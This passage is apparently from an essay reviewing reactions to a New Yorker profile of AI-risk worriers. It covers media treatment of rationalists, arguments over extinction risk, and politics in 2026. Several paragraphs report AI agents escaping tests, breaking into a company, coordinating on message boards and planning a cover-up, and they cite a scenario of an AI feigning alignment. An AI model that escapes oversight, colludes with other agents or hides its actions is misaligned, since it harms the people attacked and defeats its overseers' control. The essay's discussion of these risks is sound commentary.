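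Some rationalists called the essay the best outside account of their movement, while others thought it unfair. The most substantial reply was that the time gained by a pause is for technical research on alignment, which accumulates even if political institutions do not improve. Others pointed out that most AI-policy groups were asking for transparency from developers and more safety research, not a pause. These replies address the charge of aimlessness better than they address the essay's account of the history, which several critics accepted. The essay's warning about the military has held up fairly well. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a national security risk because the company would not let its models launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance, and OpenAI took over the work. However, there is no sign that the doomers' lobbying caused the Pentagon's interest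 in AI.

The summer of 2026 changed the political situation. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a technology company. An independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents had built message boards to coordinate the attack, and had planned a cover-up. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Politicians in Washington made new demands for regulation, and within days Altman, Amodei and Musk were all calling for a slowdown.

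Hubinger's position shows that people with the movement's beliefs now hold senior jobs at a leading developer, but many in the movement doubt that this gives them influence over what the company builds. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) summarizes the complaint that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that in February it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Accelerationists were among the signers, so the number is a better measure of distrust of Anthropic than of fear of extinction.

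The best evidence of a political recovery is that month's midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that campaign groups favoring AI safety had done well, that those funded by the AI industry had done poorly, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also found that AI had decided few votes outside some local races. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, and the movement has not yet won a law, though its prospects of getting one are better than they were in 2024.

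Voters also had their own reasons. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the issues candidates campaigned on. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology-policy institute at Cornell University, said during the Musk trial that the public's view of AI was "quite negative" and seemed to be getting worse. That negative view helps anyone who wants to restrain the companies, but it does not mean the public has adopted the doomers' beliefs.

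Those beliefs also became associated with violence. In April 2026, days after the investigation appeared, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Fortune (2026) described the 20-year-old suspect as an AI doomer. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems, said he had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its forum. It said none explicitly called for violence. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that Altman called the New Yorker investigation "incendiary". He also wrote that fear of AI "is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

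### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that when AI company heads such as Altman, Amodei and Musk repeat the doomers' warnings of extinction, they benefit whether or not they are sincere. The warnings draw attention from harms that are already happening, such as the use of AI in war and the pollution from data centers. She adds that much of any new investment in AI safety would probably go to the companies that profit from AI. Prospect raised a similar objection in early 2024, asking for more attention to biased systems that help decide criminal cases and welfare claims.

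Marantz and Farrow provide some of the best evidence for this charge. Marantz says that Altman's early message that his product was frightening enough to need regulation turned out to be a "very good sales pitch", especially for recruiting scientists who were afraid. Leike called the superalignment team "a pretty effective retention tool". In these cases OpenAI benefited from the fear and then failed to do much of the safety work it had promised.

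The charge fits 2026 less well. By then, fear of extinction was prompting employees to resign and politicians to demand new rules, and Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the latest warnings. It is also unclear whether the warnings crowd out other concerns, since opposition to data centers and bans on AI in classrooms were growing in the same months. Futrelle's article in The Nation, another left-wing publication, came out on the same day as Lennard's and drew the opposite lesson, that the warnings are a reason to regulate aggressively. Companies could still use a distant danger to win weak rules on present harms, and what they say about particular bills will show whether they are doing so.

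Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, thinks the fear itself is mistaken. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025 in which a superintelligent AI pretends to be aligned and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker mocks the precision of such numbers and remarks that 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, was only six weeks away. This is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030 and the authors' median dates were later than 2027.

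Pinker's more serious arguments go back to his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that it does not come with a desire to dominate. He also thought it absurd that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it. He is not against AI safety, which he distinguishes from "AI doom", and he signed the statement against Anthropic.

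The usual reply to Pinker's first argument is that an AI could be dangerous without wanting to dominate. Altman made this reply in a 2015 blog post that the investigation quotes, writing that a superhuman machine might not care about people either way and might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. Pinker's argument about testing was more convincing in 2018 than it is after the summer of 2026, when agents from several companies got out during tests. None of those agents was superhuman, and people could find out afterward what they had done. Developers might not get that second chance with a much more capable system. Pinker and Alexander disagree most about whether such a system is likely to exist soon.

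## How did people inside and outside the community receive the article?

Only about ten public reactions to Marantz's article are easy to find. Most are short, several only a sentence or two, and none comes from Grace, who had the most at stake. The sample is too small to show what the AI-safety community as a whole thought, let alone the magazine's readers. It includes two objections worth testing: that Marantz wrote too much about people and too little about ideas, and that he left out the field of AI ethics.

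### The community's response

Covarrubias called the article "surprisingly good" and "honest, balanced, and even funny". He also thought it showed AI safety in a good light, so he is not an ideal judge of its balance. His Effective Altruism Forum post linking to the article received a score of 66 and no comments. The forum gives established users stronger votes, so fewer than 66 people may have voted.

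Zvi Mowshowitz wrote two sentences about the article in *AI #55* (2024), an issue of his weekly newsletter. He described it as "largely a profile of Katja Grace" and added, "Reaction seems positive." In the same issue he spent many paragraphs on another article, about a reported revolt at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, over the expected hiring of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz wrote that any crisis at the agency came from a "vile systematic, deliberate smear campaign". Since he rebutted coverage he considered hostile and only linked to coverage he considered fair, the lack of argument over Marantz's article is mild evidence of approval, although it would look much the same if most people had not read the article.

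The Center for AI Safety lists the article among press coverage on its website. The Center therefore probably did not consider the article harmful, but the listing does not show that it liked the article.

### Why a fair hearing stood out

Covarrubias was surprised, and earlier press coverage helps explain why. In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, was preparing an article about Scott Alexander's blog, then called Slate Star Codex. Alexander, a psychiatrist, did not want his patients to connect him with his writing, so he deleted the blog when he learned the paper planned to print his surname. About 8,000 people signed a petition in his support. He left his job at a clinic, and by the time Metz's article came out in February 2021 he was blogging again under his full name.

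*A grand anticlimax* (Aaronson, 2021) gives the most detailed complaint about Metz's article. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who knew the rationalists but didn't quite belong to them, had spent many hours helping Metz. He objected that the article insinuated bad motives through its choice of words and facts, though he did not accuse it of any false statement. For example, Metz wrote that the founders of DeepMind feared AI could turn against humanity, and so felt they were "among the only ones who were prepared to build it" safely. Aaronson showed how a friendlier writer could have used the same fact to introduce them as voices for caution in a mad rush to invest. He made 14 such points, and said he had told Metz about all of them before publication.

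If Aaronson is right, more interviews would not have helped. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the same controversy, explains why. A journalist has to simplify twice, first when choosing whom to see and what to ask, and then when fitting the results into a small space. Both choices depend on what the journalist already thinks is important. The essay considers this a much more common source of bias than malice, and rejects the theory that the Times set out to destroy Alexander. But it blames the paper for making the problem worse, and quotes a former editor who remembered reporters hunting for stories to match a "narrative" planned up to a year ahead. His recollection alone does not show how this article came about.

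The New Yorker had a better record with these readers. In July 2020 Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote about the dispute between Alexander and the Times. According to The Scholar's Stage, most of Alexander's readers disagreed with parts of the article but accepted it as fair, and there was no wave of angry posts. In 2022 Lewis-Kraus profiled William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism. A reviewer from inside the movement called the profile a model of its type, "for good and ill but mostly good". The reviewer thought effective altruism had become powerful enough to deserve public scrutiny, and credited Lewis-Kraus with considering, then rejecting, the idea that MacAskill was acting in bad faith.

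*My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (2024), by the rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis, contains the only direct comparison with Marantz's article. Davis met Metz five days after the article went online. Friends had warned him that Metz was "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Davis told Metz that he and others he had talked to found both Marantz's article and the 2020 New Yorker piece "much more fair" than Metz's article in the Times.

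Davis's main example was a passage that linked Alexander to the political scientist Charles Murray and then to Murray's views on race and IQ. Davis said the post in which Alexander had sided with Murray was about whether anti-poverty programs work. Metz replied that what he had written was true, that the community often discussed race and IQ, and that the story was based on a lot of reporting. He had not read Marantz's article, and he thought the 2020 piece had been unfair to him. Not every commenter on the interview sided with Alexander. One argued that a newspaper could hardly report on an influential person and withhold a name that anyone could find in five minutes.

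Marantz's article thus benefited from comparison with one very unpopular predecessor. The bad press after the FTX collapse and the OpenAI crisis probably lowered expectations further. The quarrel with the Times has continued. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025), Davis complains that a new article by Metz pushes a "rationalism as religion" angle too hard for a news story.

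### Did Marantz write too much about people?

Covarrubias also mentioned a critical response posted by Paul Crowley, who appears in the article. Most of Crowley's concerns seemed to be that Marantz focused on the people he interviewed at the expense of the ideas they were discussing. Crowley's objection is known only from Covarrubias's one-sentence summary.

Crowley does not seem to distrust journalists on principle. Tom Chivers met rationalists through Crowley while writing a book about them. A commenter under Aaronson's post advised people to treat most interviews "as you would treat talking to the police", but made an exception for Chivers. Aaronson thought Chivers's book was much better than any of the articles. It also had far more room for arguments than a magazine feature.

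The passages that readers reposted online support Crowley. Marantz introduces Yudkowsky as "a bearded guy with a fedora, a petulant demeanor" and a very high p(doom). In another passage, a guest praises Scott Alexander's latest post, which discusses major advances in AI safety. Grace sheepishly explains that she and Alexander are dating, but that she doesn't always remember to read him. The passage describes the couple but not the advances. When the excerpts reached a forum hostile to the rationalists, one commenter doubted that Yudkowsky had really taught himself calculus and another insulted Alexander, but neither discussed whether AI is dangerous.

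Some of this is just how The New Yorker writes profiles. Two years earlier, a reviewer of Lewis-Kraus's MacAskill profile had similarly complained that the magazine's style demands irrelevant detail, and that Lewis-Kraus had named girlfriends and buildings with no thought for privacy. But the style apparently doesn't prevent a writer from engaging with ideas, since the same reviewer found that Lewis-Kraus did so, and that he defined utilitarianism neutrally when he could easily have caricatured it.

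It is harder to tell how much of the argument reached Marantz's readers. Boing Boing's *What am I going to do?* calls the article an in-depth look at "the leading arguments on both sides", which sounds like a direct answer to Crowley. But the captcha story impressed its writer most, and the version he read left out how much the testers had helped. He then worked out his own doom scenario, in which AI takes all the jobs, the economy collapses, people revolt, and AI crushes them. This differs from the loss of control that alignment researchers mostly worry about. *New Yorker article on AI debate* quotes Marantz's definition of p(doom) but still misunderstands the term. These are only two readers, and the mistakes may be their own, but both took away more of the alarm than of the argument.

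Crowley's objection goes too far if it means that the people are irrelevant. Nobody can check a p(doom), so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the people who offer one, and knowing how they live and whom they listen to helps. Grace's relationship with Alexander is a small piece of evidence about how independent their opinions are, even if it looks like gossip. Her essay on slowing AI down answers objections that he had collected. Suppose ten people in Berkeley each put the risk at 20 percent, after years of reading the same blogs and arguing with one another. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's opinion but much weaker than ten independent opinions.

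A portrait of those ten people could not show whether 20 percent is a good estimate. They might all have taken it from the same argument, and their clothes, friendships and dinner conversation would look the same whether that argument was sound or bad. So neither the article's friendliness, which pleased Covarrubias, nor Yudkowsky's fedora is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Whose views did the article leave out?

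Dan Turkel raised a different objection in a letter in The New Yorker's April 8, 2024, issue. He wrote that the worriers and the accelerationists do not speak for the whole field and that the article did not include AI ethicists.

Other readers' descriptions suggest that he identified a real problem. The Boing Boing writer divides the "very smart people" with opinions about AI into those who want to speed it up and those who expect it to kill everyone, though he allows that both could be right. In a MetaFilter discussion, *"I actually think that AI fundamentally makes us more human." (BOOOO)* (2024), a commenter recommended what is almost certainly Marantz's article as "an interesting piece" that set doomsayers against the other side. Most AI researchers worry more about other harms than about extinction, so a reader who took these two camps for the whole debate would misunderstand them.

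Marantz does quote Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist and one of the best-known researchers in AI ethics. "The same people cycle between selling AGI utopia and doom," she told him, and added that the billionaires who build the technology fund all of them. She criticizes both camps, but the quotation doesn't mention the harms she studies. Turkel's objection holds if it means that the article doesn't present the field's own concerns, but it is too strong if it means that nobody from the field appears.

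A 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, is an example of the criticism a longer hearing might have included. It argues that the doomsayers' hype about hypothetical risks is "a misguided bet with our future", and that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. The warning about dogmatism is reasonable, particularly after FTX, but fear of extinction does not depend on longtermism. A 5 percent chance of AI killing all eight billion people now alive would amount to 400 million expected deaths, without counting future people. The dispute is about whether 5 percent, or any such estimate, is credible.

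Marantz presented his subjects as a subculture, and a profile of a subculture does not have to give equal space to everyone who disagrees with it. The omission would be more serious in an article presented as an account of the whole debate about AI. Some readers evidently read it that way, which a magazine can expect when it publishes a long feature on a subject most people know little about.

*New Yorker article on AI debate* calls the article informative but biased, because Marantz concentrates on what AI will do and neglects what people will do with it. The post compares this to discussing how children develop without mentioning their parents. Its main example is the atomic bomb. Early atomic physicists mostly did not connect their work with weapons, but they supported building the bomb after hearing rumors that Hitler's government was working on one. The post attributes the destruction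 that followed to the people who studied the atom rather than to the atom itself.

Misuse is a real danger, and the bomb example would also suit Grace's essay on AI races. But the author assumes that AI, like the atom, has no goals of its own. The author expects a system to do whatever its designers want, whether that is running hospitals or wiping out part of humanity, and ends by proposing that people simply tell AI to sustain humanity and the Earth. The alignment researchers in Marantz's article would be glad to do that, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how to make a very capable system obey.
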